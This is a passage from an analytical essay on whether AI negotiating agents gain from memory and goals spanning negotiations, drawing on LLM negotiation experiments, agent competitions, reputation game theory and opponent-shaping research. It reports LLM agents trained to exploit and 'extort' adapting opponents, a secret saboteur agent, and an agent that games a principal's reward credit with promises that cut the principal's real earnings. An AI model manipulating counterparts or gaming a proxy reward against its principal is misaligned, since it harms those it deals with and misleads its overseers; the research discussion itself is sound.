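Kong and colleagues isolated the effect of memory by comparing two agents that differed only in whether they remembered past games. In their trade simulation, each episode is a five-year game among six countries. The full agent carried its records, its profiles of other countries and its strategic guidance from one game to the next. The copy had the same components, but everything stored in them was erased after each game. Both ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024. Each played 20 games in a row, controlling three countries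 against a plain prompted agent that controlled the other three and kept nothing between games. Kong and colleagues repeated the series with three random seeds.

Over the first three games, the two agents scored about the same on the index of economic health, with the full agent averaging 58.2 and the forgetful copy 58.4. Over the last three, the full agent averaged 73.2 and the copy 65.2. A simpler agent that kept a memory only within each game finished at 62.5.

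The forgetful copy gained 6.8 points although it was designed to carry nothing over between games, and Kong and colleagues do not explain why. The agents played the games in the same order and from the same starting conditions, so the later games may have been easier for all of them. The gain could also be due to chance, since each average covers only nine games. Whatever the cause, it probably helped the full agent too. The final gap of 8.0 points is therefore a better estimate of what memory added than the full agent's rise of 15.0.

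In one case that Kong and colleagues describe, the agent learned across games which request to a trading partner was worth making. In an early game, it controlled a country that exports manufactured goods and asked the partner for a larger share of its vehicle market. The unmet part of the country's vehicle export target fell only from 0.18 to 0.17. In a later game, the agent asked the same partner for a modest share of the machinery market and a limited tariff cut. The partner signed, and the unmet part of the machinery target fell from 0.22 to 0.09.

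Kong and colleagues also built the agent up one part at a time and measured the index at each stage:

| Parts included | Index |
|---|---|
| None | 51.6 |
| Records of past deals and their results | 55.3 |
| Records and opponent profiles | 59.0 |
| Records, profiles and planning | 63.9 |
| Records, profiles, planning and written reflection on results | 68.8 |

Each part helped, but the contribution of the earlier ones may depend on the order in which Kong and colleagues added them. These figures come from a separate round of matches against four other types of agent, not from the 20-game series, so they can't show how the 8.0 points divide among the parts. The same team designed the simulation and the agent, and acknowledges that delayed results favour memory and reflection. The advantage may not carry over to a simple sale, where the seller learns the payoff at once.

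### Competitions with storage

The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition has changed its rules on memory several times. According to *Learning in automated negotiation* (Renting, 2025), agents could first store information between sessions in 2013, but they couldn't learn about particular opponents because the opponents were anonymous. The organisers withdrew the option in 2014 and brought it back in 2017 and 2018 for repeated sessions with the same opponents. They restored it again in 2021, under rules so complicated that only two of the eight entries learned anything between sessions. In 2022 agents could save whatever they liked. The competition's main league, the Automated Negotiation League (2023), still allowed storage, but by 2025 it disqualified agents that passed data from one negotiation to another.

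*ANAC 2017* (Aydoğan, Fujita and colleagues, 2021) describes a competition in which groups of three agents met five times to negotiate over the same set of issues. The winner, PonPokoAgent, ignored the history and picked one of five concession patterns at random at the start of each session, so that opponents couldn't predict it from earlier sessions. The second- and third-place agents both used their history. One raised its acceptance threshold to match the last deal it had made, and the other refused to go below the best offer it had ever received from those opponents.

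The 2022 league provides better evidence. Aydoğan, Baarslag and colleagues (2023), in *The 13th International Automated Negotiating Agent Competition*, describe the set-up, in which each of 19 agents met every other agent 50 times, with new issues and preferences each time. An agent knew its opponent's name and could look up its notes on that opponent. Eleven of the 19 entries used the storage. Renting then ran the tournament again and wiped each agent's storage after every session. The eleven ranked as follows by average payoff:

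| Agent | Rank with storage wiped | Rank with storage kept |
|---|---|---|
| ChargingBoul | 1 | 1 |
| LuckyAgent2022 | 4 | 2 |
| DreamTeam109Agent | 17 | 3 |
| SuperAgent | 2 | 4 |
| CompromisingAgent | 6 | 6 |
| LearningAgent | 18 | 7 |
| AgentFO2 | 5 | 9 |
| ProcrastinAgent | 9 | 11 |
| PinarAgent | 13 | 12 |
| Tjaronchery10Agent | 19 | 17 |
| SmartAgent | 8 | 19 |

With storage, five of the eleven learning agents moved up in the ranking, four moved down and two stayed in place. The top four were all learners, and the eleven averaged a payoff of 0.666 with storage, compared with 0.623 for the eight agents that didn't learn. But some of that lead reflects better design in general. ChargingBoul records how late an opponent began to concede in the previous session and then waits about as long before conceding itself, but it came first even without storage, as Shymanski also points out.

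DreamTeam109Agent keeps a list of acceptable deals for each opponent and lengthens it after a poor result. It also records how fast the opponent usually replies, so that it can tell when a round is probably the last and accept whatever is on offer. Its jump from 17th to 3rd suggests that memory helps, but may overstate how much. Renting warns that an agent built around its notes may become dependent on them. With its notes wiped, such an agent may do worse than one designed to work without them.

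Agents that learn from past negotiations can also do worse. SmartAgent fell from 8th place to last when it could remember earlier ones. In a longer tournament of 1,000 rounds, AgentFO2's payoff declined as it gained experience.

The value of memory also depended on the opponents. Renting considered what would happen if two people each had to choose one of the 19 agents to negotiate for them. If both chose MiCROAgent, each would earn 0.820, and neither could do better by switching, since the best alternative earned 0.764 against MiCROAgent. MiCROAgent has no memory of earlier sessions. It ranks all possible deals by its own payoff and moves one step down the list whenever the other side makes a new offer. It came only 10th in the tournament because it did poorly against weak opponents, which learners could exploit. Renting concluded that learners may lose their advantage when only strong opponents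 are left.

### Whether any of these agents looked ahead

In both studies, the agent that remembered more earned more, but neither agent's rule for choosing gave any weight to the next episode. Liu and colleagues' agent chooses the draft with the highest simulated payoff by the end of the current episode, and Kong and colleagues score each five-year game separately. These results are therefore not evidence for persistent goals, since memory can help an agent that doesn't take early losses to profit later.

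One feature of Liu and colleagues' method comes close to a goal that spans negotiations. They instruct the model that plays the opponent to assume the reply that would be best for the agent when it is unsure how the opponent would reply. Designers of learning programs often use this kind of optimism to make a program try new things. Here it makes the agent bolder with unfamiliar offers, and any refusal is recorded for later use. The agent may therefore earn a little less in an early episode but learn a little more from it. But when the agent evaluates a draft, it doesn't count what it would learn from a refusal. It makes the offer because it overestimates what the offer will earn now, so the researchers who wrote the instruction are the ones planning for later episodes.

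Tjaronchery10Agent, from the 2022 league, is a more doubtful case. It refuses to concede in its first few sessions with an opponent, to force the opponent to accept bad terms. If this hasn't worked after three sessions, it becomes slightly more willing to concede. The early stubbornness could be meant to build a reputation for toughness that helps in later sessions, or it could be a tactic the designers expected to work in each session. The agent finished 17th and reached a deal in only 68% of its sessions. The league ranked agents on their average over all sessions, so designers had a reason to give up early payoff for larger payoff later. Renting treats most of the entries as black boxes, so other designers may have tried this too.

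All of these results come from simulations in which programs bargained with each other for artificial payoffs. The language models were small or more than a year old by late 2026. Kong and colleagues' opponent never learned from earlier games, and eight of the 19 agents in the 2022 league didn't learn between sessions either, so a learner often faced an opponent that stayed the same between meetings. Renting adds that human negotiators may use tactics that the competition's programs don't. A supplier that notices a buyer keeping notes can also change its habits, which would make the notes out of date.

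An episode-bounded agent also learns only what it happens to find out while pursuing the best deal in the current negotiation. Suppose the seller with a cost of 43 faces a buyer whose probability of having a budget of 63 is 0.45 instead of 0.5. Asking 62 earns 0.45 × 19 = 8.55 on average and asking 52 earns 9, so the seller asks 52. Both kinds of buyer accept, so the seller learns nothing about the budget. Asking 62 once would cost 0.45 on average but reveal the budget, which would raise the average payoff from every later sale to this buyer from 9 to 13.5. A seller whose objective ends with each sale has no reason to give up the 0.45, so it asks 52 every month and never learns the budget.

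## When a goal that spans negotiations raises the payoff

A seller who also counted next month's sale would ask for 62 once, giving up 0.45 now to gain 4.5 next month, because the buyer's answer would still be useful then. A negotiation can affect later ones in other ways too. A buyer who felt pressed too hard may not come back, and traders who hear how a negotiation went may change what they demand in the next one.

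### A buyer who may come back

Suppose a seller gains 10 from a sale at a high price, after which the buyer returns with probability 0.5. At a lower price the seller gains 7, and the buyer returns with probability 0.8. If the seller keeps to one price for as long as the buyer keeps returning, the value *V* of that policy is the gain from this sale plus the chance of being in the same position again:

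*V* = gain + (probability of return) × *V*, so *V* = gain / (1 − probability of return)

| | High price | Low price |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from this sale | 10 | 7 |
| Probability that the buyer returns | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| Expected number of sales | 2 | 5 |
| Expected total gain | 20 | 35 |

An agent with an episode-bounded objective compares 10 with 7 and charges the high price every time, which costs its principal 15 per buyer. A complete record of past buyers would let the agent predict the return rates exactly, but it wouldn't change the agent's choice, because those rates don't appear in the sum it maximises. Better haggling wouldn't close the gap either. Getting 12 per high-price sale instead of 10, with the same return rate, would raise the total per buyer only to 24. The agent would need 17.5 per sale to match the low price.

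The low price costs the seller 3 now and raises the buyer's chance of returning by 0.3, so it is better when a returning buyer is worth more than 10. If this is the last possible sale, a returning buyer is worth nothing, so the seller should charge the high price. If one more sale is possible, a returning buyer is worth exactly 10 and the two prices tie. If two or more further sales are possible, the low price is better.

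These totals give future gains the same weight as present ones. A seller who discounts the future prefers the low price only if the discount factor δ is above 2/3. The result also depends on how often the low price brings buyers back. If it did so only 60% of the time, the low price would be worth 17.5, and the agent that considered only the current sale would have made the better choice.

### Frightening off the next challenger

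Reputation can extend a deal's effects to people who took no part in it. In the *chain-store game*, devised by the economist Reinhard Selten, a firm has a monopoly in many towns and faces a potential rival in each one in turn. Suppose that if the rival stays out of a town, the monopolist earns 2 there and the rival gets 0. If the rival enters and the monopolist shares the market, the rival gains 0.5 and the monopolist gets 0. If the monopolist starts a price war instead, the rival loses 0.5 and the monopolist loses 1.

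Selten pointed out that starting a few price wars early on to scare the other rivals fails if everybody knows these payoffs. In the last town, the monopolist has nobody left to scare, so it will share the market, and the rival will enter. A price war in the town before it can't change that, so it is pointless too. The same reasoning applies to each earlier town, so every rival enters and the monopolist earns nothing.

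In *Reputation and Imperfect Information*, Kreps and Wilson (1982) changed one assumption by letting the rivals believe there is a small chance that the monopolist is "strong", meaning that it prefers fighting to sharing. Suppose the chance is 10% and there are 100 towns. A monopolist with the ordinary payoffs can then gain by acting like a strong one, and the first 97 rivals stay out. It earns 194 from those towns instead of 0, without fighting a price war.

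The threat works because the monopolist would carry it out. If a rival entered with 49 towns still to come, fighting would cost the monopolist 1 and keep 46 later rivals out, which is worth 92. Near the end, the pretence becomes less convincing. An ordinary monopolist fights the 98th rival only a third of the time. Adding the 10% chance that the monopolist is strong, the probability of a price war is 40%, so the rival expects to gain 0.6 × 0.5 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.1 and enters. If the monopolist does fight, Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is strong from 10% to 25%, and the 99th rival is then indifferent between entering and staying out.

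An episode-bounded monopolist would share the market with the first rival that entered, since a payoff of 0 is better than −1. Every later rival would see this and enter too.

Milgrom and Roberts (1982), in *Predation, Reputation, and Entry Deterrence*, reach a similar result from a different doubt, rivals' suspicion that the firm may be following a simple rule, such as always fighting. In their model, a reputation is worth more, and a firm will pay more to acquire it, when more markets are still to come and when the firm discounts later profits less. Their examples include the "fighting ships" that shipping lines used to undercut new competitors, although they admit that it is hard to tell whether the lines meant to deter others.

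In both models, every rival sees all the earlier moves but not the incumbent's payoffs. The reputation depends on those payoffs being hidden, because a rival who knew them could work out that the price wars were a bluff.

### A reputation built inside one deal

*Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) applies the same idea to two parties dividing a single surplus. Each party might be an *obstinate type*, which always demands a fixed share and refuses anything less. Most parties are flexible, but a flexible party can gain by pretending to be obstinate. If both sides can make offers often enough, the negotiation becomes a waiting game in which each repeats its demand until one gives in completely.

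Let α₁ and α₂ be the shares the two demand, adding up to more than 1, and let *r*₁ and *r*₂ be the rates at which they lose value by waiting. After the opening moment, party 1 gives in at the rate

λ₁ = *r*₂ × (1 − α₁) / (α₁ + α₂ − 1)

This is the rate that makes party 2 indifferent between waiting and giving in. The longer party 1 holds out, the more likely party 2 thinks it is that party 1 is obstinate. If party 2 initially gives this a probability of *z*₁, it becomes certain after a time *T*₁ = −ln(*z*₁)/λ₁. The formulas for party 2 are the same with the numbers swapped. In equilibrium both parties must become certain at the same time, so the party with the longer *T* must sometimes give in at the start.

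Suppose that a seller and a buyer each demand 60% of the surplus and lose value at a rate of 10% a day. Each gives in at a rate of 0.1 × 0.4/0.2 = 0.2 a day. The buyer thinks there is a 10% chance that the seller is obstinate, and the seller thinks there is a 1% chance that the buyer is. At these rates, the seller would have to hold out for 11.5 days before the buyer was certain it was obstinate, while the buyer would have to hold out for 23. The buyer is therefore in the weaker position and gives in immediately with probability 0.9. The seller gets 0.9 × 60% + 0.1 × 40% = 58% of the surplus on average, and a flexible buyer gets 40%. If both had started at 1%, neither would have given in immediately, each would have averaged 40%, and delay would have used up most of the remaining 20%.

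The only observer in this model is the other party, which sees only the present negotiation. Neither party needs to care about later deals, so a seller whose goal ends with this negotiation has as much reason to act obstinate as one with a persistent goal. Economists call the result a reputation, though here it is a tactic for the current deal.

However, the seller's earlier deals could raise a buyer's initial suspicion to 10%. In the 43/63 sale, where the surplus is 20, raising it from 1% to 10% would increase the seller's average payoff from 8 to 11.6. If walking away from one deal worth 8 were enough to do that, the seller would recover the loss within three further deals, provided the next buyers heard that the seller had walked away.

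According to a result by Roger Myerson, described in *Reputational Bargaining*, when only one party might be committed to its demand and both are patient, that party gets close to the full share it asks for. Laboratory subjects also behave roughly as the theory predicts. In *Bargaining and reputation*, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015) ran Abreu and Gul's game with obstinate types mixed in and found that subjects imitated those types.

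### Cooperating because there is a next time

Suppose two firms trade every month, and each can be honest about its limits or bluff. Each earns 3 if both are honest and 1 if both bluff. If only one bluffs, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. In any single month, a firm earns more by bluffing, whatever the other firm does. Economists call a game with this structure a *prisoner's dilemma*, and usually call the two moves cooperating and defecting.

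Now suppose that each firm stays honest until the other bluffs, and bluffs in every month after that. With a discount factor δ, a firm compares

honesty for ever: 3 + 3δ + 3δ² + … = 3/(1 − δ)

bluffing now: 5 + δ + δ² + … = 5 + δ/(1 − δ)

Honesty is at least as good as bluffing when δ ≥ (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5. At δ = 0.6, honesty is worth 7.5 and bluffing 6.5, while at δ = 0.4, honesty is worth 5 and bluffing 5.67. δ can also be the probability that the relationship lasts another month, so these two firms can stay honest as long as the chance of it ending each month is no more than 50%.

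The condition makes cooperation possible but does not guarantee it. If two firms both bluff every month, neither can do better by changing its strategy alone, however patient they are. If both know which month will be the last, Selten's argument about the last town applies, and both bluff from the start. *Tracking Representations in LLM Reasoning Traces for Iterated Games* (2026) points out that trust is also hard to rebuild after a betrayal, for both people and language models.

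Some language models cooperate less when a game is likely to end sooner, as this theory suggests. *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models* (2025) reports prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which each round had a 10%, 25% or 75% chance of being the last. With the payoffs above, cooperation could survive the first two settings but not the third. After being exploited, Google's Gemini models resumed cooperating 3.4% of the time in the 10% setting and 1.7% of the time in the 25% setting. In the 75% setting they defected. OpenAI's models became more forgiving as the chance of ending rose from 10% to 25%, even though the incentive to cooperate was weaker.

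Affonso (2026), in *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, told 25 models that their game would last ten rounds, with the same payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. Against a tit-for-tat opponent, which cooperates first and then copies the agent's previous move, an agent that counts only the current round would defect ten times and earn 5 + 9 × 1 = 14. An agent that always cooperates would earn 30, and one that cooperates for nine rounds and defects in the tenth would earn 32.

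The models' behaviour varied enormously:

| Model | Cooperation in round 1 | Cooperation in round 10 | Cooperation overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 99–100% | 56.9% | 71.5% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.9% | 0% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5 Nano | below 2.7% | below 2.7% | 1.5% |

Gemini 3 Pro behaves as one would expect of an agent that cooperates for the sake of later rounds. Claude's cooperation in round ten can't have that purpose, because there are no later rounds. Claude is like the seller who still accepts 47 after learning that the buyer is about to emigrate. Affonso suggests that these models may treat cooperation as worthwhile in itself, but can't rule out that they don't reason backwards from the last round.

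These moves were made within one announced game, so they don't show what the models would give up to benefit in a separate negotiation next month. The strongest models also played each combination of game and opponent only once. A cooperative model isn't necessarily a soft bargainer, either. In Affonso's bargaining games, the models that played each other demanded between 32% and 51% of what was on offer, regardless of how much they cooperated elsewhere.

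### Steering an opponent that learns

A learning opponent gives an agent another reason to look ahead, because today's move changes what the opponent will do next. For example, the seller using fictitious play, here without the random noise, sets each month's price at 52 or 62 by counting how often the buyer has been willing to pay 62. The count stands at 11 months out of 20, so the seller asks 62. A buyer with a budget of 63 who cares only about this month is willing to pay it, because a gain of 1 is better than nothing. The same is true every month after that.

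A buyer who cares about the whole year refuses to pay 62. After four refusals, the count of acceptances is 11 out of 24, so the seller expects to earn 0.458 × 19 = 8.7 at 62 and switches to 52, which earns 9. The buyer lost 4 in total by refusing and now gains 11 a month. Over twelve months, the patient buyer earns 88 and the short-sighted one earns 12. The seller's income fell from 19 a month to 9, even though each month it chose the price with the highest expected income given its record.

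Researchers call this *opponent shaping*. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) describes the best-known early method, LOLA, which Foerster and colleagues introduced in 2018. When a LOLA agent adjusts its strategy, it takes into account how its play will change the opponent's next adjustment. Two LOLA agents playing the repeated prisoner's dilemma arrived at tit-for-tat. But the method requires knowing the opponent's learning rule, involves noisy calculations, and accounts for only one adjustment ahead.

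In 2022 Lu and colleagues removed these limits with M-FOS, a method that treats each game as a single step in a larger game. An outer agent chooses how an inner agent will play the next game, the opponent learns from the result, and the outer agent is rewarded for the whole series. The outer agent doesn't need to know how the opponent learns, because it can observe how the opponent's play changes from one game to the next. M-FOS outperformed LOLA agents in the repeated prisoner's dilemma.

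Garcia Segura and colleagues adapted this approach to a language model, Google's small Gemma 2 with 2 billion parameters. They trained it in series of five episodes, each of 20 rounds. The opponent, a copy of the same model, updated itself after every episode to earn more in the next one. The shaper updated itself only after the series, to maximise its total reward across all five episodes. It could also see a running count of how often each outcome had occurred. The average rewards per round after training were as follows:

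| Game | Two ordinary learners | Shaper | Shaper's opponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 |
| Chicken (each wants the other to swerve) | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 |
| Matching pennies (one side's gain is the other's loss) | about 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 |
| Stag hunt (both gain most by coordinating) | 1.30 each | 3.96 | 3.96 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper cut its cooperation sharply, then held it at a level that kept the opponent cooperating, and finally reduced it slowly to almost nothing. The opponent ended up with less than it would have earned if both had always defected. In the stag hunt, steering helped both sides. Two ordinary learners usually settled for the safe but poor option, while the shaper led its opponent to the better one.

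These results give the clearest evidence here that an objective covering a series can beat one covering a single episode, but they don't completely isolate the effect of the objective. As a control, Garcia Segura and colleagues gave one ordinary learner a summary of play, which wasn't enough to make it an effective shaper. The summary covered only the current episode, so the control doesn't separate the benefit of remembering earlier episodes from the benefit of optimizing for later ones. The agents also chose between two single-word moves, which is very different from negotiating in sentences.

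A newer method, *Advantage Alignment*, builds this kind of influence into an agent's training signal. *Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (2026) gives the formula, published by Duque and colleagues in 2025. An action's *advantage* is how much better it is than what the agent would earn on average in that situation. With one opponent and some scaling factors left out, the formula is

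adjusted advantage = own advantage now + (sum of own past advantages) × (opponent's advantage now)

Suppose a seller can make a tough offer, with an advantage of +1 for itself and −2 for the buyer, or a generous one, with −1 for itself and +2 for the buyer. If the seller's past advantages add up to +1, the tough offer scores 1 − 2 = −1 and the generous one −1 + 2 = 1. If they add up to −1, the tough offer scores 3 and the generous one −3. The training therefore rewards the seller for being generous after things have gone well for it and tough after they have gone badly, which gives a learning buyer a reason to treat the seller well.

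An agent can steer its opponent within one game if the opponent adapts quickly enough. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues at Google (*Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*, 2026) trained an agent on 100-round prisoner's dilemmas against many simple opponents, and it learned to identify an opponent's habits and find the best response during the game. They then froze this agent and trained a second one against it. The second agent learned to *extort* the first, exploiting the way it adapted to push it into cooperating on unfair terms. When two such extorters trained against each other, each pushed the other towards cooperating, and both cooperated more.

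The extorter's reward covered a single game, so it needed no goal beyond that game. It could exploit its victim because the victim adapted. A negotiator that adjusts its offers to the other side's behaviour may therefore need protection, even in a one-off sale, from counterparts that have learned how it adjusts.

*Reputation in Marketing Channels* (2002) models repeated bargaining between a buyer and a seller who are unsure about each other. It finds that a forward-looking buyer does best if the seller thinks there is a significant chance that the buyer will pay a high price, so looking poor or stubborn isn't always the best strategy.

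### What a reputation is worth among people

A reputation for toughness can hurt human negotiators. In *Tough guys finish last*, Tinsley, O'Connor and Sullivan (2002) paired novices with more experienced negotiators to bargain by email. They told half the novices that their counterpart was an expert at claiming value for themselves. The reputation was invented, but these novices judged their counterpart's intentions more harshly and made less effort to find deals that suited both sides, and the pairs' joint gains were lower. Experienced negotiators normally got more out of the deal than novices, but those with the tough reputation lost that advantage.

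*Let Your Reputation Precede You*, from Harvard's Program on Negotiation, describes a series of studies by Tinsley and O'Connor. Negotiators with a reputation for toughness did worse than those the other side knew nothing about, and those with a reputation for effective collaboration did better.

This seems to contradict the chain-store models, but those models reward a monopolist for keeping competitors out, and the parties in Abreu and Gul's model divide a surplus of fixed size. In a negotiation over several issues, however, the parties have to reveal their priorities to find the best deal, and people reveal less to someone they fear. Toughness is probably more useful to an agent that only negotiates prices than to one that negotiates supply contracts.

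Satisfaction with one negotiation can also carry over into the next. In *The objective value of subjective value*, Curhan, Elfenbein and Eisenkraft (2010) had people negotiate twice. Those who were more satisfied with the first round earned more in the second, individually and jointly, even after the researchers controlled for first-round earnings. Satisfaction also predicted how willing they were to negotiate with the same person again, but first-round earnings did not. So the probability of return in the seller's calculation may depend partly on how the agent treats the buyer, and treating the buyer well can cost much less than a price cut. However, the study measured satisfaction and didn't assign it, so satisfied people may just be easier to deal with.

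A bad first outcome can make the next negotiation fail. Carnegie Mellon University reports an experiment in which pairs of people answered trivia questions for money. Some pairs first had their earnings split equally, while in others everything went to whoever had answered more questions correctly. All the pairs then answered more questions and negotiated over how to divide the new earnings. Those with the unequal history failed to agree about three times as often, even though the experimenters had imposed the split and the person who lost out had no particular reason to blame their partner.

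Cooperating to build a reputation helps a negotiator only if other people notice. Anderson and Shirako (2007), in *The Origins of Reputation*, followed business students through weeks of negotiation classes. The students' reputations for cooperativeness only weakly reflected their behavior. The link was strong for students who were already well known and almost absent for the rest. A little-known negotiator could therefore give up money in deal after deal to seem cooperative and get very little in return.

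Software agents can keep a complete record of everyone they meet, which ought to make reputations more reliable, but they don't always act on that record. In *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026) had five language-model agents, one of which was secretly trying to prevent agreement, negotiate 20 projects in a row. After each project, the agents scored how much they trusted one another, and only those scores carried over. In one setting with xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast, agents without scores agreed 45.5% of the time, and agents with scores but no advice about using them did no better. With both scores and advice, agreement rose to as much as 68.5%. Random scores with the same advice gave 55.5%, so some of the gain may not depend on accurate trust.

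Their results also suggest how much being trusted helps. Agents accepted offers that were good enough for them 46% to 58% of the time if they trusted the proposer, and 19% to 42% of the time if they didn't. Much of the difference comes from the saboteur's offers, which most agents had learned to distrust. None of the agents had a reason to make a sacrifice to earn trust, so the experiment measures the benefit of a good reputation but doesn't show whether an agent would give something up to build one.

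### When looking ahead adds nothing

If this buyer will never return and nobody else will hear about the sale, the seller in the first table should take 10. An agent with a persistent goal would also take 10, unless it mistook the buyer for a future customer. The obstinacy that Abreu and Gul describe still works in such a sale, because it needs only one deal and one observer.

Anonymity removes the gains that depend on what other people know. Suppose rivals in the chain-store game can't see what happened in other towns, and each still thinks there is a 10% chance that the monopolist is strong. An ordinary monopolist who fought every rival would lose 100 over 100 towns and deter nobody, because each rival would decide as if its town were the only one. The episode-bounded rule, which shares every market, earns 0, so it is now better.

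However, only one side has to be recognisable. In the returning-buyer example, the seller could treat every customer as a stranger and still earn 35 instead of 20, as long as customers recognised the shop. Similarly, an agent that negotiates under a new name each time can't build a reputation, but the company it represents can, if the other side knows whom the agent works for.

An agent with a goal that spans negotiations also can't influence the other side if the other side's behaviour never depends on earlier deals. If the seller always asks 62, a patient buyer who refuses for a year earns nothing, while a short-sighted buyer earns 12. Looking ahead can still help in early episodes, as when a seller asks 62 to find out a buyer's budget. But Liu and colleagues point out that an agent learning episode by episode approaches the best possible average payoff against an opponent that never changes,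 so this advantage shrinks as the number of past episodes grows.

An agent's choices now can affect its later payoffs even when its opponents aren't sophisticated learners. A buyer who leaves for good after one expensive purchase isn't modelling anyone, but a seller that charges 7 too rarely will still lose that buyer's business.

A seller who always asks 62 also earns 19 a month from a buyer with a budget of 63, while the seller who learned from its record ended up with 9. The fixed price protects the seller from being steered, even if it has no concern for next month. But it would also lose every buyer whose limit really is 53, and someone has to forecast the results over many sales to decide whether that risk is worth taking.

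## Whether the principal can hold the long-run interest for the agent

The agent that haggles doesn't have to be the one that makes this forecast. A principal can make it and add the result to the agent's payoff, as in the earlier case of a bonus of 9 for selling to a regular buyer at 47. To see why this need not lose anything, take the long sum that defines a persistent goal and put everything after the first term in a bracket:

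*u*ₖ + δ(*u*ₖ₊₁ + δ*u*ₖ₊₂ + …)

The bracket is the continuation value, and today's offers can affect it only through the situation they leave behind, which economists call the *state*. Let *V*(*s*) be the highest total a negotiator can expect to earn from state *s* onwards. Then

*V*(*s*) = max [*u* + δ*V*(*s*′)]

where *s*′ is the state at the end of the current episode, the maximum is over all ways of negotiating it, and both terms are averages if chance plays a part. This is the Bellman equation, the foundation of *dynamic programming*, a method for solving a long problem as a series of short ones. A negotiator that maximises the right-hand side in every episode also maximises the whole series. So if the principal tells the agent δ*V*(*s*′) for every state in which the deal could end, the agent can treat those figures as part of the price and ignore later episodes. Its objective is episode-bounded,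 but it makes the same offers as an agent with a persistent goal and the same information.

### A credit for the returning buyer

In the returning-buyer example, an episode-bounded agent chose the high price, with a gain of 10 and a 50% chance that the buyer returns, over the low price, with a gain of 7 and an 80% chance. It did so even though a returning buyer is worth 35 to a seller who charges the low price. Suppose the principal now credits the agent with 35 for each buyer who will return. The high price then scores 10 + 0.5 × 35 = 27.5 and the low price scores 7 + 0.8 × 35 = 35, so the agent charges the low price. The agent can now get the two return rates from a record of past buyers, which was no use to it before.

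The credit can be rough, since any figure above 10 favours the low price over the high one. Too large a credit does harm only if the agent has further ways to be generous. Suppose there is also a giveaway price that earns 3 and brings back 88% of buyers, which is worth 25 per buyer in the long run:

| Credit for a returning buyer | High price scores | Low price scores | Giveaway scores | Principal's total per buyer |
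|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 7 | 3 | 20 |
| 20 | 20 | 23 | 20.6 | 35 |
| 35 | 27.5 | 35 | 33.8 | 35 |
| 60 | 40 | 55 | 55.8 | 25 |

Any credit between 10 and 50 leads to the right price. A shop that has always charged the high price would see from its books that a returning buyer is worth 20. That figure is wrong because it reflects a bad policy, but it is within the range, so it still leads to the right price. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper on training AI agents, proves a general version of this. An agent that maximises its immediate reward plus the value of the next state under some existing policy does at least as well as that policy. If the existing policy is the best possible one, the agent's choices are optimal too.

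A principal can also reward the agent for gathering information. The seller who faced a 45% chance of a 63 budget earned 0.45 more a month on average by always asking 52, but never learned the buyer's limit, which would have added an average of 4.5 to the next sale. If the principal credits the agent with 4.5 for finding out, asking 62 scores 8.55 + 4.5 = 13.05 and asking 52 scores 9, so the agent asks 62.

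### Where the credit goes wrong

An agent with a persistent goal also has to estimate *V*, so the difficulty of estimating it isn't by itself a reason against having the principal do it. The choice depends on which of them knows more. The principal may know that the company will drop the product in March, while the agent may have noticed that the buyer was about to walk out.

Principals often can't put a figure on what they want. One employee in Anthropic's office market told Claude that, among coworkers, it was important to be "thought of as nice and not a haggler." The employee had stated a long-run interest, but Claude still had to guess how many dollars of each sale it was worth. Baarslag, Kaisers and colleagues (2017), in *Computers That Negotiate on Our Behalf*, write that people also tire of answering a system's questions, and that uncertainty about future needs makes it hard to promise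 or request anything specific for later.

Their paper also describes how to avoid the estimate by negotiating future deals together with the present one. If two neighbours trade electricity today and again tomorrow, each trade on its own is a contest over who gets more. If they negotiate both trades together, one can give way today in return for power tomorrow, and a choice between two outcomes followed by a choice among three becomes a single choice among six. Similarly, the seller who considered taking 47 instead of 55 to keep a customer could ask for a signed order for next month. The agent then bargains over the second sale within the same episode, so nobody has to guess its value.

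The principal's list of states may also leave something out. Suppose the agent gets its credit of 35 for any buyer who will return, and finds that 80% return if it charges the high price and promises 6 off next time. This scores 10 + 0.8 × 35 = 38, better than the low price. But a buyer who holds a promise is worth less than one who doesn't. If the agent makes the promise at every sale, the principal earns 10 from the first visit and 4 from each later one, for an average total of 26 instead of 35. Deducting 6 from the agent's score for each promise would fix this, but only after someone noticed the promises. Similarly, the agent that bought its owner a second copy of his own snowboard lacked information about what he already owned.

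The list should also include what the other side has learned. *An Essay on Bargaining* (Schelling, 1956) describes a party that refuses to give way because the other side "would revise your estimate of me in our other negotiations." The patient buyer who taught a price-counting seller to come down from 62 to 52 earned 88 over a year by refusing at first. Accepting 62 in the first month earns 1, but it leaves the seller's count in a state from which the buyer can earn only 66 in the remaining eleven months, compared with 88 after a refusal. A principal who knows how the seller sets its prices can credit the buyer's agent with the difference, 22, for refusing. If the seller in fact always asks 62, the same credit makes the agent refuse all year, and the buyer earns nothing.

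Credits go out of date as well. Suppose a competitor opens, and the low price now brings back only 60% of buyers. The agent records the drop, but nobody updates its credit of 35. The low price scores 7 + 0.6 × 35 = 28 and the high price still scores 27.5, so the agent keeps charging the low price and earns 17.5 per buyer when it could earn 20. The smallest credit that favours the low price has risen from 10 to 30, and the credit of 35 now overstates the value of a returning buyer. Baarslag and colleagues warn that an agent that ignores changes in its user's preferences may pursue outdated objectives, and they recommend asking the user again whenever the expected benefit outweighs the bother to the user.

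A principal who checks results may not see that anything is wrong. Anthropic ran its market in four parallel versions and gave some participants the weaker model in one version and the stronger model in another. Of these 28 people, 17 preferred the stronger model's set of deals and 11 preferred the weaker model's. They rated individual deals as about equally fair, 4.05 and 4.06 on a seven-point scale, although the weaker model sold the same items for less. To correct a relationship credit, a principal would have to notice something subtler than a low price.

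These failures would also hurt an agent with a persistent goal if it had the same gaps in its knowledge, but it could revise its estimate mid-conversation without waiting for anyone. A principal can recover part of that advantage by giving its agent a rule instead of a number, such as "35, or nothing if the buyer is moving away."

### Delegates who can't give way

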